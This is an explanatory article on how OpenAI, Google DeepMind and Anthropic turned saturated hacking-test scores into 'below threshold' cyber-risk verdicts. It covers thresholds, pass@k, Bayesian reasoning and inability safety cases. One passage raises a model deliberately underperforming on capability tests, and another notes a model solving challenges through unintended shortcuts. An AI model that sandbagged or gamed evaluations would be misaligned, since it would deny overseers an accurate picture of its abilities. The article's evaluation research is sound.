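# How AI developers judged cyber risk below threshold after their tests were saturated

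## Thresholds, tests and what it means for a test to be saturated

Before releasing a new AI model, the largest developers test whether it could help someone cause severe harm. The areas they check include hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and the automation of AI research. The most relevant developers here are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Anthropic, which makes Claude. At release, each company publishes a system card or similar report that lists the safety tests it ran and its conclusions.

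Between November 2025 and September 2026, the hacking scores in these documents rose fast, and models solved nearly every task on some tests. Several times the developer still published a verdict of "below threshold", meaning that the model was not yet capable enough for the company's own policy to call for stronger safeguards. How a developer gets from a score to a verdict depends on how it worded its thresholds, what its tests consist of and how it counts a success.

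### Why developers set thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its thresholds on how a model could contribute to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI describes the ability a model would need to contribute to such harm, then tests for it. If a model has that ability, OpenAI must not release it until safeguards reduce the risk far enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

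Developers can base a cyber threshold on the computing power used to train a model, on an estimate of the risk it poses, or on its abilities. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares these options. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Computing power is easy to measure, but a model trained with more of it is not always more dangerous. An estimate of the likelihood and size of the risk would be the most direct trigger, but it is very hard to produce reliably. Ability is a better guide to risk than computing power and easier to measure than risk, and it has become the most common basis for cyber thresholds. Applying these thresholds still takes judgment, because many companies set them at "significant" or "meaningful" help to an attacker, and the Forum concedes that its members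 have no agreed measure of either.

### The cyber thresholds

OpenAI's definitions of its two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical, use several technical terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw, typically code. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened target is a system with up-to-date protections, usually with defenders watching it.

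A model reaches High, OpenAI's lower threshold, if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. Either of two capabilities is enough. The first is "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", which covers every stage of an attack from first reconnaissance to the final objective. The second is "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", meaning flaws that would matter in a real attack. At High, OpenAI requires tighter security around the model, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misbehaviour by the model before large-scale internal use.

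In December 2025 OpenAI paraphrased its High threshold for a general audience, and the paraphrase differs slightly from the framework. A model can reach High in two ways. The first is looser in the paraphrase, which covers models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, whereas the framework requires a model to automate an operation. For the second, the paraphrase is stricter because it requires working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, while the framework requires only that the vulnerabilities be operationally relevant.

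There are also two ways to reach Critical. A model with suitable tools reaches it if it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal. OpenAI restated both conditions shortly before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and confirmed that either one is enough. Broadly, High capability makes existing kinds of danger considerably worse, while Critical capability introduces a new kind with no ready precedent. Critical therefore requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. The 2025 framework commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards required.

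Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. The one for hacking in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is Cyber Uplift Level 1, which a model reaches by giving attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the extra ability, speed or saving that a model gives a human attacker, and Google measures it against a world without generative AI. Unlike OpenAI's thresholds, which list things a model can do, Google's describes an effect on the people who use the model.

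Google estimates that effect largely as a reduction in cost. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past fifteen years and divided each into seven phases. One or two experts went through each attack with Google and estimated what each phase had cost. Google then estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

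Google sets an alert threshold on its tests, below the CCL, to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next risk assessment. When a model crosses this threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which may involve only extra testing if the model is still far from the CCL. If a model reaches the CCL, Google recommends a minimum level of security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and it may release the model to outsiders only after an internal review of a safety case, a written argument that its protections have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

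Anthropic set no formal cyber threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's list of members' thresholds includes one for Anthropic, the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". But under Anthropic's policy, the company watches and investigates this ability, and a model that reached it would not trigger a fixed set of safeguards. A Claude model therefore could not be above or below a cyber threshold in the way that a GPT model is above or below High.

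### Three kinds of test

Most of the hacking tests in these reports are of three kinds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which covers a model built for programming, includes all three.

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a self-contained hacking puzzle that a model solves by recovering a hidden string of characters, called the flag. In a web puzzle, for instance, the model has to break in through a network service to a machine running faulty software, run its own code there and read the flag. OpenAI gives the model a Linux computer with common hacking tools installed. It used to report results at high-school, college and professional level, and now reports only the professional set, where every puzzle takes at least two linked steps to solve.

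Other tests measure whether a model can exploit publicly known flaws in real web software, such as the software behind an online shop. OpenAI uses CVE-Bench, a public set of 40 such tasks, and got 34 of them running. The model receives a general description of its goal but no hint about the flaw. It has no access to the source code, so it has to find the flaw by probing the site from outside.

A cyber range is an emulated computer network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. One of OpenAI's scenarios, Printer Queue, first appeared in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). The model has to reach a computer on the network that holds a failed print job, find the sensitive information in that job and use it to get into another machine. OpenAI expects a model to excel on all three kinds of test before rating it High.

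Google's main test, the "key skills" benchmark, began as a set of 50 CTFs, 12 of them hard. The CTFs cover separate tasks, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Google expected this set to become too easy for models, and it built a second set of 13 challenges with the same outside partner. Each new challenge simulates a complete attack and is more like a cyber range than a puzzle.

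### Counting successes

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators run each task repeatedly. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A larger k can raise the score a great deal. If p is the chance of success on a single attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a task on 20% of single attempts would therefore solve it at least once in twelve attempts about 93% of the time.

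On a test made up entirely of such tasks, the same model would score 20% at pass@1 and about 93% at pass@12. But a model that reliably solves two tasks out of ten and never solves the other eight scores 20% on both measures, because repeated attempts only help on tasks that the model solves some of the time.

The developers count successes differently, even within a single report. For its professional CTFs, OpenAI runs each puzzle 16 times and reports pass@12. For CVE-Bench, it reports pass@1 to measure how consistently the model succeeds. On the cyber range, a model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 trials succeeds. Google counts a challenge as solved after one success in 10 to 200 attempts, depending on the model and the difficulty. The number of attempts matters for hard tasks, because a model that succeeds on 2% of single attempts has about an 18% chance of solving the challenge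 in 10 attempts and about a 98% chance in 200.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates a capable model from a more capable one. Google's 12 hard CTFs had almost reached this point by November 2025. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of them, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. A later model could solve only one more, so a slightly better model and a much better one could both score 12.

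Passing a preset mark is different from saturating a test. Developers choose in advance a score on each test that will count as a warning, and they may place it anywhere on the scale. OpenAI calls these scores "indicative thresholds", and Google's alert threshold works in much the same way. They apply to test results, whereas a capability threshold such as High applies to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass the company's indicative thresholds on all three kinds of test. However, it passed 12 of 15 scenarios on the cyber range, so a stronger model could still have scored higher. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, was both above Google's alert threshold and close to the ceiling of the test.

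Developers can also add harder tasks to a saturated test so that it can measure improvement again. In December 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed 9 of the 11 scenarios on OpenAI's cyber range, or 82%. Two months later, OpenAI had added four scenarios, all of which the model failed, so its score was 60% even though it had passed the same nine scenarios. A percentage on a range is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scenarios it covers.

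Models have been using up this headroom quickly. On OpenAI's CTFs, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, December 2025). OpenAI credits part of the improvement to compaction, which lets a model continue a long task after its working memory fills up. GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher still, and GPT-5.3-Codex only matched it. Equal scores can mean that the test is nearly saturated or that the newer model is no better at this sort of puzzle.

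Saturation extends beyond the developers' own tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, from July 2026, quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months". In the same article, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, describes the public hacking benchmarks as "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. His company's agents had beaten all of them within four weeks, but with additional training and human expertise. The result is therefore better evidence of what a skilled team could get out of the models than of how an ordinary release would score.

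### The verdicts

The table gives the main cyber verdicts from November 2025 to September 2026. "Treated as High" means OpenAI applied the safeguards for High as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic (2026) included extensive dangerous-capability tests in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, but could not give a comparable cyber verdict because it had no formal cyber threshold.

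OpenAI based its statement that GPT-5.5 was below Critical on the zero-day route, and did not mention the other route in the same passage. It placed no model at Critical until the late summer of 2026, when its *Safety overview* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, at that level. OpenAI released Astra the same day with stronger protections. According to OpenAI, Astra can discover zero-days in many hardened systems and turn them into exploits without step-by-step human guidance, provided it has suitable tools and access.

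| Model | Developer | Date | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | Alert threshold met, CCL not reached | Solved no new end-to-end challenges |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | Below High | Exploited web flaws too inconsistently |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI | December 2025 | Below High | Operations still not consistent enough |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | Treated as High | Passed all three preset marks |
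| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | No threshold verdict | Anthropic set no cyber threshold |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | High, below Critical | No zero-days across hardened systems |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | Critical | Zero-days across many hardened systems |

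## How a test result can rule a capability out

Each below-threshold verdict in the table is based on something the model failed to do. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not exploit web flaws consistently enough, and Gemini 3 Pro solved no new end-to-end challenges. A failure can support such a verdict because a model with the dangerous capability ought to have succeeded. A success cannot support it, so once a model passes every test, the developer has no test results that show it is below the threshold.

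### Necessary and sufficient tests

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could attack a well-defended company network without human help. It gives the model a set of hacking puzzles and reasons as follows:

1. Any model that could attack the network would be able to pass the puzzle test.
2. This model cannot pass the puzzle test.
3. So this model could not attack the network.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The critic could argue that a model might be bad at puzzles but still good at attacking networks, or that this model failed only because the developer tested it poorly.

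Passing the test does not show whether the model could attack the network, because passing is necessary for that capability but not sufficient. Every surgeon could pass a school biology exam, but so could many people who cannot perform surgery.

Passing a test can also be sufficient to show that a model has a capability without being necessary for having it. A model that breaks into a well-defended network on its own has shown that it can do so. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes such a success as a lower bound on what the model can do. Failing the same test is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a capable model might fail on one network and succeed on the next.

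A good test for ruling a capability out is easier than the real task, so that a model with the capability would almost certainly pass. But models pass easier tests first as they improve, so a developer that relies on such tests should expect them to saturate while its models are still below the threshold. It will then need another kind of evidence.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, applies the same logic in what it calls a "bottleneck assessment". Experts identify abilities that attackers need and often lack, and the developer tests whether the model supplies them. If the model lacks one of these abilities, the developer can treat the risk as low. If it has them all, the Forum suggests precautionary safeguards or a threat simulation, in which testers re-enact large parts of an attack from end to end.

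The Forum also lists ways a bottleneck assessment can go wrong. The experts may choose the wrong bottleneck, so that a model fails the test but still helps an attacker in a way nobody checked. A model that fails with today's tools may pass with next year's. An attacker may also combine two models that each have an ability the other lacks, so the pair could be dangerous even if both models fail the test.

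### OpenAI's three skills and three tests

OpenAI derived its rule for High from past attacks. It studied earlier cyber incidents that caused severe harm through either of the two routes to High. In the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI reported that every one of them had required three skills:

- discovering advanced exploits that matter in real operations
- automating an attack from beginning to end in pursuit of a goal
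- operating consistently, so that the attacker can scale up the damage or avoid discovery

OpenAI associated three tests with these skills. Professional CTFs test whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities, the cyber range tests whether it can carry out whole attacks, and CVE-Bench tests consistency. In November and December 2025, OpenAI labeled both the CTFs and the cyber range "vulnerability identification and exploitation". It did not relabel the range "end-to-end cyber operations" until February 2026.

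OpenAI calls excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a model that falls short on any one of them is below High, while one that excels on all three may still not be High. GPT-5.3-Codex excelled on all three in February 2026, and OpenAI treated it as High without asserting that it was. *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, also interprets the label as a conservative choice that a warning score can trigger.

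OpenAI later applied the same reasoning to the Critical threshold. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. It did not conclude that Astra had reached the threshold until 1 September, after gathering more evidence. Concluding that a model has reached a threshold requires positive evidence, so it is a separate finding from being unable to rule that out.

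The rule for High depends on three assumptions: that future severe attacks will need the same skills as past ones, that a model must have all three skills to count as High, and that a model with a skill will do well on the matching test.

Past attackers were people, who lost time and risked discovery with each failed attempt. A model might cause similar harm by making very many attempts that each take little effort. When OpenAI warned about its coming models in December 2025, Axios noted that longer periods of autonomous work were making brute-force attacks of this kind more feasible. A study of past incidents also cannot cover methods that nobody has used yet.

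The assumption that all three skills are required seems to conflict with OpenAI's definition of High, under which either route is enough. A model that could find and exploit operationally relevant vulnerabilities by itself but failed on the cyber range would meet the definition, yet the rule would place it below High. OpenAI would presumably answer that past incidents needed all three skills whichever route they took. That may be a good reason to worry less about such a model, but the definition doesn't require all three skills.

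The cyber range has no active defenders and less clutter than a real network. A model that fails there would probably fail against a hardened target too, so this limitation does not weaken the case for ruling a capability out. CVE-Bench has a more serious limitation because it covers only web applications, and OpenAI itself considers flaws in these less broadly relevant to real operations than flaws in operating systems. A model that exploits websites erratically could still exploit operating systems reliably, and CVE-Bench would not detect this.

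Requiring three passes also increases the chance of clearing a dangerous model by mistake. Suppose a model that really is High has a 95% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent. It would pass all three about 86% of the time (0.95³), so about one High model in seven would fail at least one test and be judged below threshold. The real error rate is probably lower, because a model that does well on one hacking test tends to do well on the others, but each additional requirement raises it.

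### The pass marks

Whether a model "excels" depends on the pass mark. OpenAI gives no figures for its indicative thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, and the system cards from November 2025 to February 2026 do not give the cyber pass marks either. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI wrote that the CTF and CVE-Bench results did not reach "our threshold" but did not say what the threshold was.

OpenAI does publish a mark for at least one biology test, TroubleshootingBench, in which a model has to find errors in laboratory procedures. The mark is 36.4%, which was the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs who took the test for OpenAI. Because the mark is public, readers can dispute whether it is set at the right level.

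For cyber, a reader can only infer the passing mark from the verdicts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on CVE-Bench, which fell short of the mark, and that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, which met it. If OpenAI did not change the mark between the two models, it is above 87% and no higher than 90%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the two models were only about three successful runs apart out of 102.

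The pass mark for the CTFs must be above the 76% that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored. GPT-5.3-Codex passed with the same score as GPT-5.2-Codex, so GPT-5.2-Codex had presumably passed too, and its below-threshold verdict in December could not have been based on the CTFs. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the cyber range with 80%, but the verdicts don't show how far below that the pass mark might be.

Without the pass marks, outsiders cannot check that OpenAI set them beforehand or kept them fixed as it added scenarios to the cyber range. They also cannot judge the argument's main premise, that any High model would pass, which is much easier to believe if the mark is 50% than if it is 95%. OpenAI aims for tests with high recall (the share of above-threshold models that the test flags) and high precision (the share of flagged models that are above the threshold). Recall matters more for ruling a capability out,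 because any above-threshold model that the test misses is released with too few safeguards. Raising the pass mark lowers recall. The CVE-Bench mark appears to be high, since a model just short of it succeeds on nearly nine out of ten single attempts.

Samadi argues in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (2026) that readers should be able to follow each step from a result to a public claim, including the rule that turns a score into a category. If they cannot, the evaluation serves more as reassurance than as evidence. OpenAI's cyber reporting meets much of this standard. It describes the tests, gives the number of attempts and compares each model with earlier ones, but it omits the pass mark, on which the verdict depends. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, so its rules for turning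 scores into categories may change.

### How far a result should move the odds

Any real test can miss a dangerous model, so in practice a result only makes a capability more or less probable. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the probability changes. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that before testing, a developer thinks its model has a 20% chance of being above the threshold. Imagine 1,000 such models, 200 above the threshold and 800 below. The developer gives them a hard test that 95% of the models above the threshold and 20% of those below it pass. Of the 200 models above the threshold, 190 pass and 10 fail, and of the 800 below it, 160 pass and 640 fail.

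Of the 650 models that fail, only 10 are above the threshold, so a fail lowers the chance that a model is above it from 20% to about 1.5%. Of the 350 that pass, 190 are above the threshold, so a pass raises that chance to about 54%. A developer could reasonably treat a fail as ruling the capability out, but a pass leaves the question open.

Now suppose the test is saturated, so that all the above-threshold models pass and so do 95% of the others. Of the 960 models that pass, 200 are above the threshold. A pass now raises the chance that a model is above the threshold from 20% to about 21%.

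| Test | Above-threshold models that pass | Below-threshold models that pass | Chance after a fail | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 95% | 20% | 1.5% | 54% |
| Saturated test | 100% | 95% | 0% | 21% |
| Hard test, weak elicitation | 60% | 10% | 10% | 60% |

A pass multiplies the odds that a model is above the threshold by the pass rate of above-threshold models divided by that of below-threshold models. On the hard test, the rates are 95% and 20%, so a pass multiplies the odds by 4.75. On the saturated test, they are 100% and 95%, so a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.05. As long as above-threshold models pass at least as often as below-threshold ones, a pass can't lower the odds, so no number of passes can show that a model is below the threshold.

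A saturated test can still, in principle, rule a capability out. In the example, a model that failed would certainly be below the threshold. But only 40 of the 1,000 models fail, and a developer releasing its strongest model yet has little reason to expect it to be one of them. If the model passes, the developer's estimate of whether it is below the threshold barely changes.

That estimate should rise as models improve. In December 2025 OpenAI told Axios that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. If a developer starts from an estimate of 50%, a fail on the hard test still lowers it to about 6%, but a pass on the saturated test leaves it at about 51%. After that pass, the developer would need other evidence to judge the model below threshold.

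OpenAI's rule for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold does not specify how unlikely a capability must be before the company rules it out. In the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI wrote of the High threshold for AI self-improvement that it could "rule this out", but on cyber it wrote only that the model did not meet the required level of consistency. The difference may reflect lower confidence in the cyber verdict, but OpenAI did not quantify its confidence in either.

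### The argument as a safety case

Before any of these verdicts, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published a more careful version of this reasoning in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They set out step by step how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Several of them worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines this kind of "inability argument" as the claim that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

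The template starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. Developers may be unable to test for novel attacks, because nobody can list them in advance. The template addresses these through monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the argument if something new appears, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

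For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise uses the AI to find or exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer should cover at least the easiest scenarios that could cause serious harm, because an AI that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

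Next the developer chooses proxy tasks, which it can test safely and which track the real ability. In the example these are two sets of CTFs, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The developer bases the pass mark on human performance. The model must not lift the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", so the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices score without AI. Finally, the developer decides how to run the test, for instance with the model working alone or assisting a person, and reports the results.

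Developers need to justify each step separately, showing that the list of scenarios is complete, that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the mark is in the right place, and that the testers got the best performance out of the model. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", specific ways the argument could fail. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks on which the model does badly. This danger grows when existing tests saturate and the developer looks for new ones, because a model will always fail a sufficiently difficult test. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders validate the choice of tasks.

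OpenAI's rule has the same structure, with past incidents as the risk models and the three tests as proxies. But the template's example sets a much lower bar. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which solved 76% of professional-level CTFs, would very probably outscore an apprentice, so the inability argument would fail even though OpenAI found the model below High. The two results are compatible because the template lets each developer decide how much risk is unacceptable. A below-threshold verdict still depends heavily on which attack the developer has in mind when it sets the bar.

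Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and they propose giving each claim a probability instead, which could change the conclusion considerably. If an argument depends on five independent claims and the developer is 90% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is only about 59%. If one is false, the model might still be safe, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

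Safety cases date from the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case in such industries as a "through-life" document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system, and it includes an assessment of how confident they are in the argument. A system card, by contrast, gives a verdict at release. The Frontier Model Forum comes closer to the engineering practice by suggesting that developers could treat test results as valid for a limited period, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from a model after its release.

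### Whether a failure can set a ceiling

Barnett and Thiergart raise the most general objection to treating a model's failures as evidence that it lacks a capability. They argue that evaluations can show what a model can do but cannot establish an upper limit, because no principled method exists for telling whether testers have got the best out of it. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw, in a public hacking test called CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around it, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. It would therefore have been wrong to rule the ability out based on the 5% result.

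Barnett and Thiergart add that models can learn while they work. A model that falls slightly short on every component of an attack might learn what it lacks from the material it is working with, and testing each component separately would not reveal this.

OpenAI accepts much of this. Its framework treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". To get closer to a model's full capability, OpenAI tests with the most powerful settings and the best scaffolding available, using versions of the model that rarely refuse. When it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes, so that a model does not look incapable because it declined to answer. OpenAI says it allows for the remaining uncertainty, but it does not explain by how much. The amount matters because ruling out a capability requires at least an approximate ceiling.

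The last row of the table shows the effect of weak elicitation. If it means that only 60% of above-threshold models pass the hard test, and 10% of the others, a fail lowers the chance that a model is above the threshold from 20% to 10%, rather than to 1.5%. The fail is still evidence, but few people would call a one-in-ten chance "ruled out". Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failure proves nothing by itself. Its strength as evidence depends on how likely a dangerous model would be to fail under the same conditions, and better elicitation lowers that likelihood.

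Barnett and Thiergart also allow an exception for misuse. To assess whether criminals could use a model, testers need to find only what criminals could get it to do, which may be much less than everything it can do. Testers who can retrain the model or remove its refusals have an advantage over most attackers, provided nobody steals the model's weights. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought existing evaluations were very unlikely to meet this standard, and they doubted testers could match a well-funded state. The exception does not cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities its testers never found or deliberately underperform on the test.

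Goemans and colleagues are more optimistic. They treat good elicitation as one more claim that a developer can support with evidence. In their view, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and training until further effort brings little gain, watch public leaderboards for new techniques, and set the pass mark low enough to leave room for later improvement. Testers sometimes admit that they have not done enough of this. In its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, Irregular found that the model could not complete multi-stage attacks, but added that other scaffolding and elicitation might be necessary to find its upper limit.

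In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart proposed that regulators require companies to state and defend every assumption behind an evaluation, and that development stop if a company cannot do so. For a judgment that a model's cyber risk is below threshold, those assumptions would include that a dangerous model would have passed the tests and that the testers had done enough to help it pass.

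### Three ways to reach "below threshold" after a pass

A developer whose model has passed the existing tests can treat the model as above the threshold. To judge it below the threshold instead, the developer can point to a harder test that the model fails, argue that the existing tests overstate the model's real ability, or rely on expert judgment.

Developers can restore the original form of the argument by pointing to a harder test that the model fails. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. But failing a harder test can be weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold, because a dangerous model might fail it too. Suppose that only half of above-threshold models pass the new test, along with 2% of the others. If a model had a 20% chance of being above the threshold before the test, a fail lowers that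 chance only to about 11%. The new test has to be hard enough that models below the threshold fail and easy enough that a dangerous one would pass, and this range narrows as models approach the threshold.

Arguing that the tests overstate real ability can cancel the effect of a pass, but it cannot make the capability less likely than the starting estimate. The developer might note that a cyber range has nobody defending it, so many below-threshold models could pass. If so, a pass should count for less. In the example, raising the share of below-threshold models that pass from 20% to 95% lowers the chance after a pass from 54% to about 20%, roughly where it began. The argument therefore supports a below-threshold verdict only if the developer already had good reason to think the capability unlikely.

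Expert judgment can supply such reasons. OpenAI's framework allows for this because the company bases its decisions on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence as well as on scores. If a model has not reached its indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is below High and recommend no further action. If the group needs more evidence, it can order a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by human experts or an evaluation by an outside organisation. OpenAI's examples of what the group may do do not include clearing a model that has reached every indicative threshold, but the framework does not clearly forbid it. The experts would then have to explain why the model was still below High, and outsiders could assess that conclusion only by assessing the reasons given.

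## The argument that models cannot complete whole attacks

A developer whose model has passed the existing tests can look for a harder one that it fails, which in hacking is usually a complete attack. The developer reasons that a severe attack has many stages, so a model that can complete single stages but never all of them is still below the threshold. Google made this argument about Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. xAI had already made it about Grok 4, and OpenAI made complete attacks one of its three requirements for High.

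### Google's two sets of challenges

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of Google's 12 hard single-skill challenges and none of the 13 new multi-stage ones. Google judged that the model had passed the alert threshold because of its score on the single-skill challenges, but that it was still below the Critical Capability Level (CCL) because it had solved no multi-stage ones.

The older set, which Google calls v1, comes from a research project at Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 CTFs from the private library of Pattern Labs, a company that builds such tests. The challenges were not public, so models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The 12 hard ones require several separate insights and are difficult even for experienced practitioners, but each covers only one bottleneck in an attack. Together,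 the 50 challenges cover reconnaissance, building hacking tools, using them, and staying hidden.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, solved one of the 12 hard challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 about eight months later. This increase probably overstates how much the models themselves improved, because the earlier model could issue only 30 commands per challenge. Gemini 3 Pro also solved two of its 11 through shortcuts the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, concluded that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both.

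In a typical challenge from the newer set, v2, the model has to scout the target, exploit a vulnerability, map the network behind it and then exploit a second vulnerability. The set covers all seven types of attack that Rodriguez and colleagues chose as representative, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. Google called its v2 results preliminary but treated them as confirmation that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL.

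Google counted only complete solutions and did not report how far Gemini 3 Pro got. Under that scoring, a model that never found the first vulnerability and a model that got through three stages out of four every time would both score zero out of 13.

### What each stage of an attack costs

Google wanted its tests to show how much a model would cut the cost of a serious attack. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that this reduction in cost is the main danger of advanced AI in hacking. Some stages of an attack have always been slow, expensive or dependent on rare skills, so only well-funded groups could carry out complex attacks. If AI makes those stages easier or cheaper, more people can attempt such attacks. They propose tracking the cost of attacks as economists track inflation, by repeatedly pricing a "basket" of typical attacks and updating the basket as real attacks change.

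To find out which phases of an attack are expensive, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Ten offensive-security experts at Google each estimated the working days and direct spending needed for every phase of two attacks, assuming that a Google security expert of median skill was repeating the attack without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the working days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

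| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 19% | 7 of 13 |
| Weaponization | Builds the malicious code | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Delivery | Gets the code to the target | 8% | 4 of 13 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run the code | 10% | 4 of 13 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 of 13 |
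| Command and control | Directs the code from outside | 6% | 3 of 13 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 18% | 5 of 13 |

These are rough estimates for very different attacks. SolarWinds alone raises the last phase's average share of the cost from 11% to 18%. Still, more than half of the average cost falls in the first two phases, before the attacker encounters the target's defences.

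### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4

Google reached the same conclusion three months later but published less evidence for it. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the new model was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro and had again reached the alert threshold, but did not provide enough uplift to reach the CCL. The card gives no v1 or v2 scores, so readers cannot tell whether the model still failed every multi-stage challenge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained that Google had run the safety tests but published only a quick summary.

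The card reports one comparison, between the model with and without Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation on each problem. Once Google accounted for the extra expense, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think. The comparison fits a threshold based on attackers' costs, because a model that can do a task only at great expense saves an attacker little.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" to its framework for some risk areas. It uses them alongside the CCLs, so its assessment of a model in those areas no longer depends only on whether the model has reached a CCL.

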